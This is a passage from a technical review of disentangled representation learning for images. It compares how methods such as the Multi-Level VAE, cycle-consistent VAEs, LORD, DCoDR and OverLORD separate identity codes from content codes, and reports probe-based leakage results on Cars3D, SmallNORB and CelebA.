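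Denton and Birodkar also state their assumption that pose does not distinguish one clip from another. This assumption is less suited to the KTH videos, because each shows a single action. A raised fist and a walking stride clearly come from different clips, even if the same man appears in both. To prevent the discriminator from telling the clips apart, the encoder would have to discard some of the pose information. For KTH they set β to 0.0001, a thousandth of its value on the other datasets, which limits how much pose information is lost but also weakens the constraint.

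In another experiment, the constraint removed information the generator needed. Two handwritten digits, such as a 3 and a 7, bounced around the frame, and the content code was supposed to hold their positions. It could hold both positions, but it couldn't indicate which belonged to the 3 and which to the 7 without information about the digits themselves, which the constraint removed. The model worked only after Denton and Birodkar gave the two digits different colours.

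### Pooling the evidence about identity

Discriminators can be avoided altogether by changing how the identity code comes about. Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, sort the training pictures into groups, one per person, and give each group a single identity code. The encoder puts out a bell-shaped distribution for identity from each picture, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The model multiplies these distributions together, and the product is again bell-shaped, with

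1/σ_G² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ² and μ_G = σ_G² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ².

For example, the encoder might estimate one number of a person's identity code as 2 with variance 1 from a sharp photograph, and as 5 with variance 2 from a dark one. The pooled variance is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and the pooled mean is (2 + 2.5)/1.5 = 3. The pooled mean is closer to the estimate from the sharp photograph, and the pooled variance is lower than either original variance. More pictures of the same person lower it further.

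The loss for a group is

Σᵢ E[−log p(xᵢ | e_G, cᵢ)] + Σᵢ KL( q(cᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ p(c) ) + KL( q(e_G | all xᵢ) ‖ p(e) ).

All the pictures in a group share the code e_G, so the pose of a particular picture has to come from its content code. The content code can also hold identity, but the loss discourages this by penalizing information in the identity code once per group and information in the content code once per picture. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained on 48,880 celebrities with about eight pictures each. Singling out one celebrity takes up to 15.6 bits. Storing those bits in the shared code adds 15.6 bits to the penalty for a group, while storing them in all eight content codes adds about 125. Training therefore favors keeping identity in the identity code, provided the groups are large enough. In a group with only one picture, the penalty is the same either way, and the identity code can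 hold the pose as well.

The way the pictures are pooled also matters. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried a mixture, which averages the distributions instead of multiplying them. On celebrity photographs, swapping the content code then changed people's facial features, so the content code contained some identity information. This may be because a draw from a mixture comes from one picture's distribution, chosen at random, and does not get more reliable as pictures are added. The generator's results would then be better if some of the identity came from the content code.

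With the product, the swaps kept the facial features and carried over things like background colour and the direction of the face. Bouchacourt and colleagues also tested on 25,000 celebrities who did not appear in training. They trained a classifier on some pictures of these people and tested it on others. The classifier recognised people from the identity code about as well as from the whole code of an ordinary variational autoencoder, while the content code remained uninformative about identity.

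They also compared their model with one that had no encoder and optimised the codes directly. For handwritten digits, that model needed 40,000 rounds of optimisation to find the codes of the test images. The encoder is there to avoid this computation, although LORD later went back to optimising codes during training.

### Encoding the generated picture again

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, address the weakness of judging only pictures. They suspect that adversarial training makes the generator ignore leaked identity information, when it should stop the encoder from leaking it. Their method has no discriminator and needs only pairs of pictures that share an identity, without a label for that identity.

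Training alternates between two steps. The forward step takes two pictures of the same identity, exchanges their identity codes and rebuilds both, with the usual KL term on the content code. The reverse step starts from a content code c drawn at random from the standard normal distribution. The generator combines it with the identity codes of two arbitrary pictures, x₁ and x₂, which gives two different people in what should be the same pose. The encoder then computes the content codes of the two generated pictures, and the loss is the distance between them:

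L_reverse = E ‖ c(G(c, e₁)) − c(G(c, e₂)) ‖₁.

This step changes only the encoder, because the generator might otherwise reduce the loss by making the two pictures more alike. The loss requires the encoder to return the same code for both pictures, but that code need not be the original c. Jha and colleagues found this easier to train than requiring the original c, and it separated the codes better.

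The reverse step penalises any trace of identity in the content code, because such a trace makes the codes of the two generated pictures differ. But the loss is zero if the generator ignores the identity code completely, since the two pictures and their codes are then identical. The forward step discourages this by penalising information in the content code but not in the identity code. The constraint also applies only to generated pictures, so if they look different from real ones, an encoder could keep identity out of the content code for generated pictures but not for real ones.

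Jha and colleagues retrained two earlier methods for comparison and used a two-layer probe to predict the identity from each content code. For the sprites, which are animated game characters, the probe predicted one of ten broad classes.

| Dataset (codes of the smaller size tested) | Chance | Szabó and colleagues | Mathieu and colleagues | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | about 10% | 96.1% | 66.8% | 17.6% |
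| Sprites | about 10% | 99.6% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| LineMod, 15 rendered objects | 6.7% | 100% | 89.2% | 57.2% |

The reverse step clearly reduces leakage on digits and LineMod, but makes almost no difference on the sprites, where Mathieu and colleagues' method was already close to chance. That method's good results on faces evidently do not hold on every dataset. Even with the best content code for LineMod, a probe still identifies the object more than half the time. Leakage also depends on the size of the code. For Jha and colleagues' method, the digit probe's accuracy rose from 17.6% to 26.6% when the code had 64 numbers instead of 16.

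The worst figures belong to a method whose swapped pictures look fine, as with the leaky variant of LORD.

### When one code carries everything

Szabó and colleagues were mainly interested in what can go wrong. Their basic loss takes two pictures of the same car and rebuilds each with the other's identity code:

L_rebuild = E[ ‖x₁ − G(c(x₁), e(x₂))‖² + ‖x₂ − G(c(x₂), e(x₁))‖² ].

A model can bring this to zero by the route that Mathieu and colleagues warned of: everything goes through the content code, and the generator ignores the identity code. When one then combines the content code of a third picture x₃, showing another car, with the identity of x₁, the result is

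G(c(x₃), e(x₁)) = x₃.

The car does not change at all. Szabó and colleagues call this the shortcut problem.

One way to prevent it is to make the content code too small to hold a complete description of the picture. Szabó and colleagues tried this with computer models of about 3,000 cars, rendered from 24 directions on a white background. They kept the identity code at 1,024 numbers and used content codes of 2, 16 or 128. With the rebuilding loss alone, the swaps got worse as the content code grew. One can search for a workable size by trial and error, but the right size depends on how much the content varies, which is usually unknown.

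Their preferred remedy is a discriminator that receives pairs of pictures. A real pair is two photographs of the same car, and a fake pair is x₁ and the swapped picture G(c(x₃), e(x₁)). If the generator takes the shortcut, the fake pair shows two different cars and is easy to spot. The discriminator needs no labels beyond the pairing, so it does not grow with the number of cars. With this discriminator, the swaps were equally good at all three sizes.

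Szabó, Hu and colleagues prove in *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer* that this method works if training reaches the best possible solution. The fake pairs then have the same distribution as the real ones. Both pictures in a real pair always show the same car, so the same must be true of fake pairs, and the swapped picture must show the car from x₁. The proof doesn't constrain the content code, so it is consistent with the 96% to 100% leakage that Jha and colleagues measured for this method. A trained network may also fall short of the best solution.

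### Two cars with opposite signs

The other failure can occur even when neither code leaks. Suppose two cars, A and B, are photographed equally often from every angle between −180° and 180°. The encoder writes A's angle into the content code unchanged but reverses the sign of B's. A picture taken at 30° then gets the content code 30 if it shows A and −30 if it shows B.

The generator can rebuild every picture, since the identity code specifies which car to draw and so whether to reverse the sign. The content code also contains no information about which car is shown, because all codes are equally common for both. But if we combine the content code from A at 30° with B's identity code, the generator reverses the sign, as it always does for B, and draws B at −30° instead of 30°.

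Each car has its own frame of reference for the angle, which Szabó and colleagues call the reference ambiguity. The encoders can satisfy every constraint described so far and still have this ambiguity.

| Constraint | What happens with the reversed sign | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding with the identity code of another picture of the same car | Both pictures use the same sign convention, so the output is correct | none |
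| KL term on the content code | Reversing the sign leaves a distribution centred on zero unchanged | none |
| Picture discriminator (Mathieu and colleagues) | It receives B at −30°, a perfectly good picture of B | none |
| Pair discriminator (Szabó and colleagues) | It receives two pictures of B at unrelated angles, just as in a real pair | none |
| Code discriminator (Denton and Birodkar), with frames drawn at random | Codes of A and B are spread over the same range in the same way | none |
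| Pooled identity code (Bouchacourt and colleagues) | The identity codes are unaffected | none |
| Reverse step (Jha and colleagues) | The code 30 gives A at 30° and B at −30°, and the encoder turns both back into 30 | none |

Even the reverse step, which compares the content codes of two different cars, doesn't catch the wrong convention, because the encoder and generator share it and their errors cancel.

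To detect the problem, the training data must indicate that A at 30° and B at 30° show the same angle. Reed and colleagues' triples do this, because the target picture shows B at 30° and the output, at −30°, does not match it. Tenenbaum and Freeman's complete grid does too. When they double a vector, swaps still work because the change applies to everyone alike, but a sign that depends on the car disrupts them.

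An identity probe applied after training does not reveal the problem, because the content code is independent of the car. A probe for the angle does. Given the code 30 but not the car, it cannot distinguish 30° from −30°, so it is right half the time. The content code is missing one bit of information about the angle, which only the identity code can supply.

Szabó and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is possible whenever at least two values of the content are equally likely, not only for cars. Suppose front and rear views are equally common, and their codes are swapped for some cars but not others. The swap does not change how often each code occurs for any car. The same view then gets different codes for different cars, yet the content code is statistically independent of the car. No loss computed only from the statistics of the codes can detect this, even with unlimited data and full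 knowledge of how common each view is. With 24 equally common views, each car could have its own numbering of the views, chosen from 24! (about 6 × 10²³) possibilities. The random numbering of viewpoints in Kahana and Hoshen's discussion of alignment is the extreme form of this failure.

Trained networks mostly avoid it. Szabó and colleagues saw no case of it with cars on white backgrounds, where the viewpoint always transferred correctly. When they put a random photograph behind each car, some of the swapped cars faced the wrong way, although most still had the right viewpoint. They suspect that the more complex images caused the errors.

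The proof shows only that a bad solution exists and fits the data equally well, not that training will find it. A network that uses the same filters for every picture will tend to respond similarly to the headlights of any car, and a separate convention for each car would be harder to learn. This plausibly explains the good results on white backgrounds, but it is only a tendency, and it depends on the cars looking alike. A guarantee would require more information about how the pictures are related.

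The 15 objects in LineMod, which include a duck, a cat, a lamp and a phone, do not look alike and have no common alignment. At the same recorded viewpoint, the duck and the cat face in different directions. Jha and colleagues found that viewpoint did not transfer directly from one object to another, but it is hard to say what a correct transfer would be. Someone could align the duck and the cat by hand because both have a front, but there may be no correct way to align a lamp with a bowl.

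## Learning one code per identity, and contrastive learning within each identity

The methods of 2016 to 2018 constrain encoders, but Gabbay and Hoshen's LORD (Latent Optimization for Representation Disentanglement) starts without encoders. It stores vectors, as the bilinear model of Tenenbaum and Freeman does, but uses a neural generator and needs fewer labels. Tenenbaum and Freeman knew which pictures showed the same pose, so they could store one vector per pose. LORD receives only identity labels, so it stores one vector for each identity and another for each picture.

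### Stored vectors

On Cars3D, this means 163 identity vectors, one for each training car, and 15,648 content vectors, one for each of their pictures. All of them start as random numbers. In each training step, the generator draws a batch of pictures from their stored vectors. Training then adjusts the numbers in the vectors as well as the generator's weights, so that the drawings get closer to the originals. The loss is

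Σᵢ ‖G(e_yᵢ, cᵢ + zᵢ) − xᵢ‖ + λ‖cᵢ‖², with zᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where yᵢ is the identity label of picture xᵢ, e_yᵢ is the vector stored for that identity, cᵢ is the picture's own content vector, and zᵢ is fresh random noise. The distance between the two pictures is the perceptual loss. Gabbay and Hoshen set σ to 1 and λ to 0.001.

All 96 pictures of a car use the same identity vector, so that vector cannot indicate whether a picture shows the front or the rear. That information has to come from the content vector. The Multi-Level VAE only approximates a shared identity vector, by pooling estimates from several pictures. Pooling many pictures of each person leaves room for only a few people in a training batch, but with fewer pictures per person the result still depends on which ones were in the batch. A stored vector needs no pooling, so a batch can contain any mix of identities.

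To keep identity out of the content vectors, LORD adds noise to them and penalises their length with the term λ‖c‖². Sharing one identity vector across all pictures of a car isn't enough, because each picture still has its own content vector, which could also store which car it is. Limiting the content vector to a few dimensions isn't reliable either, since a single number with enough decimal places can hold any amount of information. The noise makes those decimal places useless. To store which car it is despite the noise, LORD would have to move the content vectors of different cars further apart, which makes them longer and increases the penalty. The identity vector has no noise or penalty, so the generator can get the same information from it without increasing the penalty.

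A variational autoencoder also adds noise, but its encoder sets the amount. Gabbay and Hoshen examined a content encoder with the usual KL term on SmallNORB. In 126 of the 128 dimensions, the mean had gone to 0 and the spread to 1, so these dimensions carried no information. The other two had large means and very small spreads, so the code was much like two numbers without any noise.

The fixed noise in LORD rules this out. With noise of variance 1, a number whose average square is P can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. To carry the 6.6 bits that specify a viewpoint in Cars3D, a single number would need a P of about 9,200, but 128 numbers could carry them with a total P of about 9.5. LORD's penalty therefore strongly favours spreading the information over many dimensions, whereas the KL term penalizes both cases about equally. The KL term does still penalize information, so a larger weight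 on it might also have kept identity out, and Gabbay and Hoshen acknowledge that it may need careful tuning.

### Encoders for new pictures

A new photograph has no stored vectors. One can keep the generator fixed and search for the two vectors that best reproduce the photograph, but with only one picture of a person, the identity vector can also encode the pose. When Gabbay and Hoshen tried this on Cars3D, a probe correctly predicted the viewpoint from the identity vector half the time.

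LORD therefore has a second stage, which trains two encoders to reproduce the stored vectors:

Σᵢ ‖G(E_e(xᵢ), E_c(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖ + α₁‖E_e(xᵢ) − e_yᵢ‖² + α₂‖E_c(xᵢ) − cᵢ‖²,

where E_e and E_c are the encoders for identity and content, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The generator keeps training too, starting from its weights at the end of the first stage. The identity encoder has the same target for all 96 pictures of a car, so it learns to ignore the viewpoint. In the end LORD does compute both codes with encoders, but these encoders learn from codes that are already separate.

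### Why an encoder starts out entangled

Gabbay and Hoshen tested the parts of LORD on Cars3D by replacing or removing them. In the table, "identity leak" is a probe's accuracy at predicting the car from the content code, and "content leak" is a probe's accuracy at predicting the viewpoint from the identity code. Chance accuracy is below 0.01 for the car and 0.01 for the viewpoint.

| Variant | Swap error | Identity leak | Content leak |
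|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders for both codes, KL term | 0.094 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Encoders for both codes, fixed noise | 0.082 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Stored identity vectors, content encoder, KL term | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Stored identity vectors, content encoder, fixed noise | 0.079 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Stored vectors, no noise or penalty | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Stored vectors, no second stage | 0.175 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
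| Full LORD | 0.078 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |

Storing the identity vectors is enough to keep the viewpoint out of the identity code, but not to keep the car out of the content code. With stored identity vectors and a content encoder, the leak into the content code is still 93% under the KL term and 22% under the fixed noise. It drops to chance only when LORD also stores the content vectors. Even without noise or a penalty, stored content vectors leak less (10%) than a content encoder with both (22%).

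The reason is probably how training begins. A network with random weights still gives similar codes to similar pictures. Two pictures of the same red car share a colour and much of their outline, so a probe can recognise the car from the code before any training. Training then has to remove this information. Stored vectors start as random numbers unrelated to the car, so training only has to avoid adding information about it. Gabbay and Hoshen ran the probe after every pass through the data and found that the encoders' content codes contained identity information from the start and often never lost it, while the stored vectors stayed almost free of it throughout.

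The loss does not favour the separated codes. The leaky version, with a content encoder and fixed noise, reached a lower total training loss than full LORD (13.34 against 13.94) and did slightly better on test images (44.44 against 44.83). LORD's success on Cars3D therefore depends on where the optimisation starts and which solution it reaches from there, and nothing in the loss guarantees the same success on another dataset.

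The reference ambiguity can also occur in LORD, with each car having its own convention for the viewpoint. The first stage has no shared encoder that would respond similarly to similar headlights, so only the generator connects the cars. Kahana and Hoshen suspect that a generator for many identities is hard to train, and that this difficulty pushes the codes towards a common convention because the generator then has less to learn. LORD's low swap error on Cars3D shows that the cars there did share a viewpoint convention.

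Gabbay and Hoshen describe latent optimisation as less sensitive to the choice of settings than training with encoders, while Kahana and Hoshen call it more sensitive. Latent optimisation is slower, and needed about twice as many iterations as training with an encoder in Gabbay and Hoshen's experiments.

### LORD against the earlier methods

Gabbay and Hoshen compared LORD with four earlier methods. They trained each of these with both a pixel loss and a perceptual loss and kept the better result. The swap errors were:

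| Method | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | 0.137 | 0.417 | 0.331 |
| Jha and colleagues | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.228 |
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.222 |
| Denton and Birodkar | 0.095 | 0.166 | 0.229 |
| LORD | 0.078 | 0.117 | 0.197 |

Each cell in the table below lists two probe results, the identity leak and then the content leak. For CelebA, the second number is the error in predicting facial landmarks from the identity code, so higher is better.

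| Method | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 3.59 |
| Jha and colleagues | 0.08 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.14 / 3.14 |
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.17 / 3.98 |
| Denton and Birodkar | 0.26 / 0.68 | <0.01 / 0.78 | 0.03 / 3.23 |
| LORD | <0.01 / 0.01 | <0.01 / 0.05 | <0.01 / 4.75 |
| Chance | <0.01 / 0.01 | <0.01 / 0.05 | <0.01 / not given |

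On Cars3D and SmallNORB, probes do no better than chance at predicting content from LORD's identity code or identity from its content code. The earlier methods were worst at keeping content out of the identity code, which is where LORD's shared vector helps most. On SmallNORB, Denton and Birodkar's discriminator removed identity from the content code as effectively as LORD did, but a probe could still predict the toy's direction from the identity code with 78% accuracy.

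For the Radboud faces, Gabbay and Hoshen treated expression as the identity. They edited images of people to show new expressions and had a classifier name each expression. The classifier was wrong 1.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for images edited with StarGAN, an adversarial method for this kind of editing, and 0.8% for real photographs.

### Comparing each car only with itself

Kahana and Hoshen returned to training with an encoder. Their method is DCoDR (Domain-wise Contrastive Disentangled Representations), where "domain" means the identity label. It differs from standard contrastive learning only in which pictures the encoder has to tell apart.

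Standard contrastive learning matches two copies of the same picture among other pictures, most of which show different cars, so make and colour are strong clues and the code retains them. When Kahana and Hoshen trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on Cars3D, a probe identified the car from the code 88.5% of the time but the viewpoint only 44.3% of the time. DCoDR compares each picture only with other pictures of the same car. Make and colour are the same in all of these, so they no longer help with matching, but the viewpoint does.

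The loss for a picture x is

L_inv = log Σ exp( sim(c(x′), c(x)) ),

where the sum runs over pictures x′ with the same identity as x, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the codes. Only the direction of a code matters for this similarity, so one can think of the codes as points on a sphere. Minimising the loss pushes the points of each car away from one another until they cover the sphere evenly.

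Bayes' rule shows why this removes identity:

P(identity | c) = P(c | identity) · P(identity) / P(c).

If each car's codes cover the sphere evenly, P(c | identity) is the same constant for every car and code. P(c) is the average over the cars, so it equals that constant too. The two cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(identity | c) = P(identity), which is the invariance requirement. This argument doesn't depend on a discriminator, which an encoder might fool.

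This assumes the even coverage is exact. Ninety-six points cannot really cover a high-dimensional sphere, and CelebA has only about twenty photographs per person. For that dataset, Kahana and Hoshen dropped everyone with fewer than 20 training photographs, which left 62% of the people and 81% of the photographs. The other methods in their comparison trained on the full training set.

Even coverage also says nothing about what the positions mean. An encoder could place the pictures on the sphere according to some irrelevant detail, or give each car its own arrangement of the viewpoints, and the loss would be just as low. Kahana and Hoshen therefore add two terms that are meant to make the code informative. One is a reconstruction loss, with a generator that receives the identity label and the content code. The other makes the codes of two altered copies of a picture similar:

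L_aug = −sim( c(A₁(x)), c(A₂(x)) ),

where A₁ and A₂ are random alterations. They also start from an encoder that has already learned from the photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection, without using its labels. A faster variant, DCoDR-norec, leaves out the generator.

### Blurring and flipping

The choice of alterations matters because the encoder learns to ignore whatever they change. Contrastive methods commonly flip pictures from left to right, which is harmless for recognising a car. But flipping a picture of a car facing left makes the car face right, so a code that is the same for both loses part of the pose. When Kahana and Hoshen trained DCoDR-norec on Cars3D with blurring as the only alteration, a probe read the viewpoint correctly 96.0% of the time. With only flipping, accuracy fell to 72.5%. Identity could be predicted only at chance in both cases, so a test for identity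 leakage alone would have missed the lost pose information. An identical code for both mirror images would limit the probe to about 50%, so the encoder had only partly learned to ignore the flip.

To choose alterations, Kahana and Hoshen trained ordinary autoencoders and measured how much each alteration changed the output relative to how much it changed the input. The ratio was 0.32 for blurring, 0.43 for higher contrast and 0.58 for higher saturation, but 0.87 for flipping. They chose the three with low ratios, reasoning that an encoder should be insensitive to changes that tend to have little effect on a generator's output. They added cropping because it scored well on SmallNORB when used alone, so the results on that dataset are not entirely independent of the choice. They did not use Shapes3D to choose the alterations.

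### Results for DCoDR

Kahana and Hoshen measured how often a probe could name the identity from each method's content code:

| Method | Cars3D | SmallNORB | Shapes3D | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 88.5% | 95.6% | 100% | 11.6% |
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | 69.7% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 13.6% |
| Denton and Birodkar | 50.4% | 95.3% | 89.2% | 8.4% |
| LORD | 0.9% | 39.3% | 70.3% | 1.9% |
| DCoDR-norec | 0.5% | 7.1% | 24.6% | 1.5% |
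| DCoDR | 0.5% | 14.3% | 24.5% | 1.7% |
| Chance | 0.5% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.2% |

The next table gives the probe's average accuracy on the other attributes (higher is better). For CelebA, it gives the landmark error (lower is better).

| Method | Cars3D | SmallNORB | Shapes3D | CelebA (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.3% | 75.8% | 99% | 1.286 |
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | 93.0% | 94.4% | 100% | 0.723 |
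| Denton and Birodkar | 90.9% | 89.9% | 100% | 0.795 |
| LORD | 94.0% | 67.0% | 99.5% | 0.862 |
| DCoDR-norec | 97.0% | 73.0% | 99.7% | 1.127 |
| DCoDR | 98.0% | 78.5% | 99.9% | 0.858 |
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On Cars3D and Shapes3D, DCoDR comes close to the ideal on both counts. It improves on LORD most clearly on Shapes3D, where LORD's content code still reveals the object's shape 70% of the time. On CelebA, the two methods perform almost equally, and both leak several times more than chance. On SmallNORB, DCoDR leaks far less than LORD but still about seven times as much as chance.

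DCoDR also takes less time to train. On CelebA, Kahana and Hoshen trained LORD in 160 hours, DCoDR in 30 and DCoDR-norec in 9. But DCoDR-norec does not work well on every dataset. They also tested retrieval across identities on shoe photographs and matching line drawings, where the right match is a shoe of the same kind in the other form. DCoDR found it 90% of the time, LORD 66% and DCoDR-norec 41%. Every method struggled on SmallNORB, where DCoDR had the best result at 26%.

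The tests of DCoDR's components also used SmallNORB. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy on identity, then its average accuracy on the other attributes.

| Version | DCoDR | DCoDR-norec |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.143 / 0.785 | 0.071 / 0.730 |
| Comparisons with all identities | 0.863 / 0.829 | 0.879 / 0.754 |
| No similarity term for altered copies | 0.057 / 0.555 | 0.021 / 0.166 |
| Standard alterations (the SimSiam set) | 0.244 / 0.643 | 0.246 / 0.658 |
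| No training on ImageNet | 0.253 / 0.701 | 0.298 / 0.716 |

Restricting the comparisons to the same identity reduces leakage by far the most. The code with the lowest leakage in the table, 2.1%, is nearly empty, with an average accuracy on direction, elevation and lighting of 16.6%, compared with about 11% for guessing. The Bayes argument does not rule out this failure. Without ImageNet training, DCoDR loses some of its advantage but still leaks less than LORD on the same photographs (25.3% against 39.3%).

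### Two results for LORD on SmallNORB

LORD's identity leak on SmallNORB is below 1% in one paper and 39.3% in the other, mainly because the two papers define identity differently.

Gabbay and Hoshen made lighting and elevation part of the identity, so the content code only had to hold the direction, which has 18 values and takes 4.2 bits. Kahana and Hoshen made the object alone the identity, so the content code had to hold the lighting, elevation and direction, which have 972 combinations and take 9.9 bits. They write that the identity is the object category, but a chance level of 2.1% fits the 50 individual toys, not the five categories.

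The noise on LORD's content code now has to let through more than twice as much information while still blocking the toy's identity, and it fails at both. Kahana and Hoshen score the three attributes separately. From LORD's content code, a probe predicted the direction 73% of the time, the lighting 90% and the elevation only 38%, the lowest elevation score of any method they list. For DCoDR the figures were 68%, 98% and 70%.

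The papers also used different probes and encoders, which could account for part of the gap. That part is probably small, because both papers report that LORD's leakage is close to chance on Cars3D, where they define identity in the same way. The lower figure is correct, but it is for an easier problem than the one faced by someone whose photographs are labelled only by object.

### When the label leaves something out

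Labels like "cat" and "dog" do not suit LORD because they don't specify attributes such as breed, which, unlike head pose, cannot carry over from a dog to a cat. *Scaling-up Disentanglement for Image Translation* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2021) gives such attributes their own code. Its method, OverLORD, fills the style input that LORD sets to zero.

An encoder computes this third code, the style code, from a randomly flipped, rotated and cropped copy of the picture. The copy still shows the breed but not the original pose. Flipping damaged the content code in DCoDR's test, but it is useful here because the style code should not contain the pose. The content code is again a stored vector with fixed noise, and it must contain whatever information the label and the style code do not. If the style is confined to one region, such as the hair, masking the rest of the picture can replace these random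 changes.

Gabbay and Hoshen tested OverLORD on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. A probe identified the kind of animal from LORD's content code 74% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sorting the photographs into 512 clusters before training LORD reduced the probe's accuracy to 53%, and OverLORD reduced it to 33%. For OverLORD without the style code, the probe's accuracy was 80%.

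OverLORD also has a discriminator, but only in the second stage, to make the pictures sharper. It reduced FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 29.1 to 16.5. But the separation got slightly worse, with a classifier recognising the original kind of animal in 42% of translated pictures instead of 38%.

OverLORD does not use its style code on CelebA, so it differs from LORD mainly in image quality. A face recogniser's similarity score between the swapped face and the intended person rose from 0.48 with LORD to 0.63 with OverLORD, and the average head-angle error fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Gabbay and Hoshen also checked how much pose and expression reveal about a celebrity's identity. A classifier that received only landmarks and pose-related labels such as "smiling" named the right person 0.1% of the time, about ten times the rate of guessing among all the celebrities.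 A content code that records pose and expression faithfully should therefore let a classifier name the right person about as often. OverLORD's content code does, but the rate for LORD's is only 0.01%, which they interpret as a loss of detail.

ZeroDIM, the method in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, extends LORD to datasets where only some of the pictures are labelled. It trains a classifier for each labelled attribute together with the generator. For a picture without a label, the generator receives the classifier's prediction, and a penalty pushes this prediction towards a single definite value. Without this penalty, the classifier could use intermediate values to pass on other information about the picture. As in LORD, a stored vector with added noise holds the information that the attributes don't cover.

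In the Cars3D experiment, the labels instead cover the viewpoint, and the remaining code should hold the car's identity. With 1,000 labels for each attribute, a linear probe recovered the direction of view from ZeroDIM's remaining code 28% of the time, compared with 43% for a version of LORD adapted to partial labels. Chance is 4%, so ZeroDIM still leaks a good deal. Its code also kept more information about the car, which the probe identified 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the adapted LORD. Leakage was much closer to chance on Shapes3D, where the probe recovered three colours, each with ten possible values, 11% to 14% of the time.

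The labels can also come from CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. For a phrase such as "blond hair", ZeroDIM labels the pictures closest to it and leaves the doubtful ones unlabelled. The adapted LORD, trained on these labels, confused attributes that tend to occur together. For example, adding a beard to a woman's face also changed the face to a man's.

### Class labels in 2025 and 2026

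Several recent papers train with class labels, but they use other datasets and measures, so their results cannot be added to the tables for Cars3D and SmallNORB. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses Cars3D, but only for training without labels.

Bach and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures on leakage, from attempts to repair the digit model whose content code revealed the digit every time. One repair trains the content codes of every digit to follow the same normal distribution. If the distributions matched exactly, Bayes' rule implies that the codes would contain no information about the digit, as with even coverage of the sphere in DCoDR. In practice, this repair reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 42.6%, where chance is 10%. The best repair, gradient reversal, trains the encoder to make a digit classifier fail, and it reduced the probe's accuracy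 to 21%. These are single runs, but they show that a trained network can remain far from meeting such a condition exactly.

Removing the digit also left the identity and content codes just as dependent on each other among pictures of the same digit. Adding a loss that targets this dependence reduced Bach and colleagues' measure of it from 0.0037 to 0.0016, but the probe still identified the digit 40% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using a smaller content code lowered the probe's accuracy from 86.9% to 44.0%, while on the digits accuracy fell only to 92.6%. A method that looks robust on one dataset may therefore depend heavily on code size on another.

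*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) replaces identity with a yes-or-no label for whether a celebrity is wearing glasses. When its generator makes faces from only the code that should not contain this information, every face has the same faint glasses, as one would expect if the code does not reveal who wears them. *CLEAR* uses class labels in a contrastive method, and its separated codes helped classifiers recognize images with combinations of class and style that were missing from the training data.

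Current face-editing systems often take the identity code from a network already trained to recognise faces. *ALADDIN* (2026) describes a loss based on such a network as standard in face swapping. *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (2025) takes its identity code from the face recogniser ArcFace because of what it calls the code's strong decoupling from other visual attributes. It describes the expression with the parameters of a 3D face model. *TEMPER* (2026), however, treats leakage of attributes from face-recognition codes as a problem to solve. It learns one mean vector for each value of an attribute and pulls the attribute codes towards it, a looser version of LORD's shared vector. A code can exclude a person's expression and still reveal their age, for example, so the two views are compatible.

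Limiting the size of the code is still common. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) uses an identity code of 32 numbers and argues that this physically limits its capacity to hold 40 yes-or-no attributes. But Gabbay and Hoshen's point about decimal places applies here, since without noise 32 numbers can easily hold 40 bits. *TraceDiffusion* also penalises the mutual information between the code and the attributes. It increases this penalty gradually over ten passes through the data so that the code can first learn to tell people apart.

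Other systems alter an encoder's input to hide what it should not encode. *DeX-Portrait* (2025) covers the eyes and mouth in the picture that supplies the head pose, and rotates the picture that supplies the expression. *BEACON* (2026), which generates videos of a given person, trains on synthetic pairs in which different people show the same expression. Identity labels alone do not provide such pairs. In a test on 80 videos that combined one person's face with another's expression, the pairs were essential for separating identity from expression.

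## What can be separated without identity labels

LORD can use one vector for all 96 pictures of a car only because the pictures are labeled by car. Most image collections lack such labels, so other researchers have tried to find the factors of variation from the images alone.

### Charging for information, or rewarding it

Beta-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues published in 2017, changes one number in the loss of the variational autoencoder:

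E[−log p(x | z)] + β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ), with β > 1.

At β = 1 this is the ordinary loss. A larger β increases the penalty on information in the codes and pushes them towards the reference distribution, whose dimensions are independent. The intuition, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), is that the factors themselves should be the most efficient way to compress the images.

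Averaged over all pictures, the KL term is a sum of two parts:

E[ KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Beta-VAE penalises both, including the information I(x; z) that the generator needs to redraw the picture. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argue that a heavier penalty on this information may be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary loss and adds

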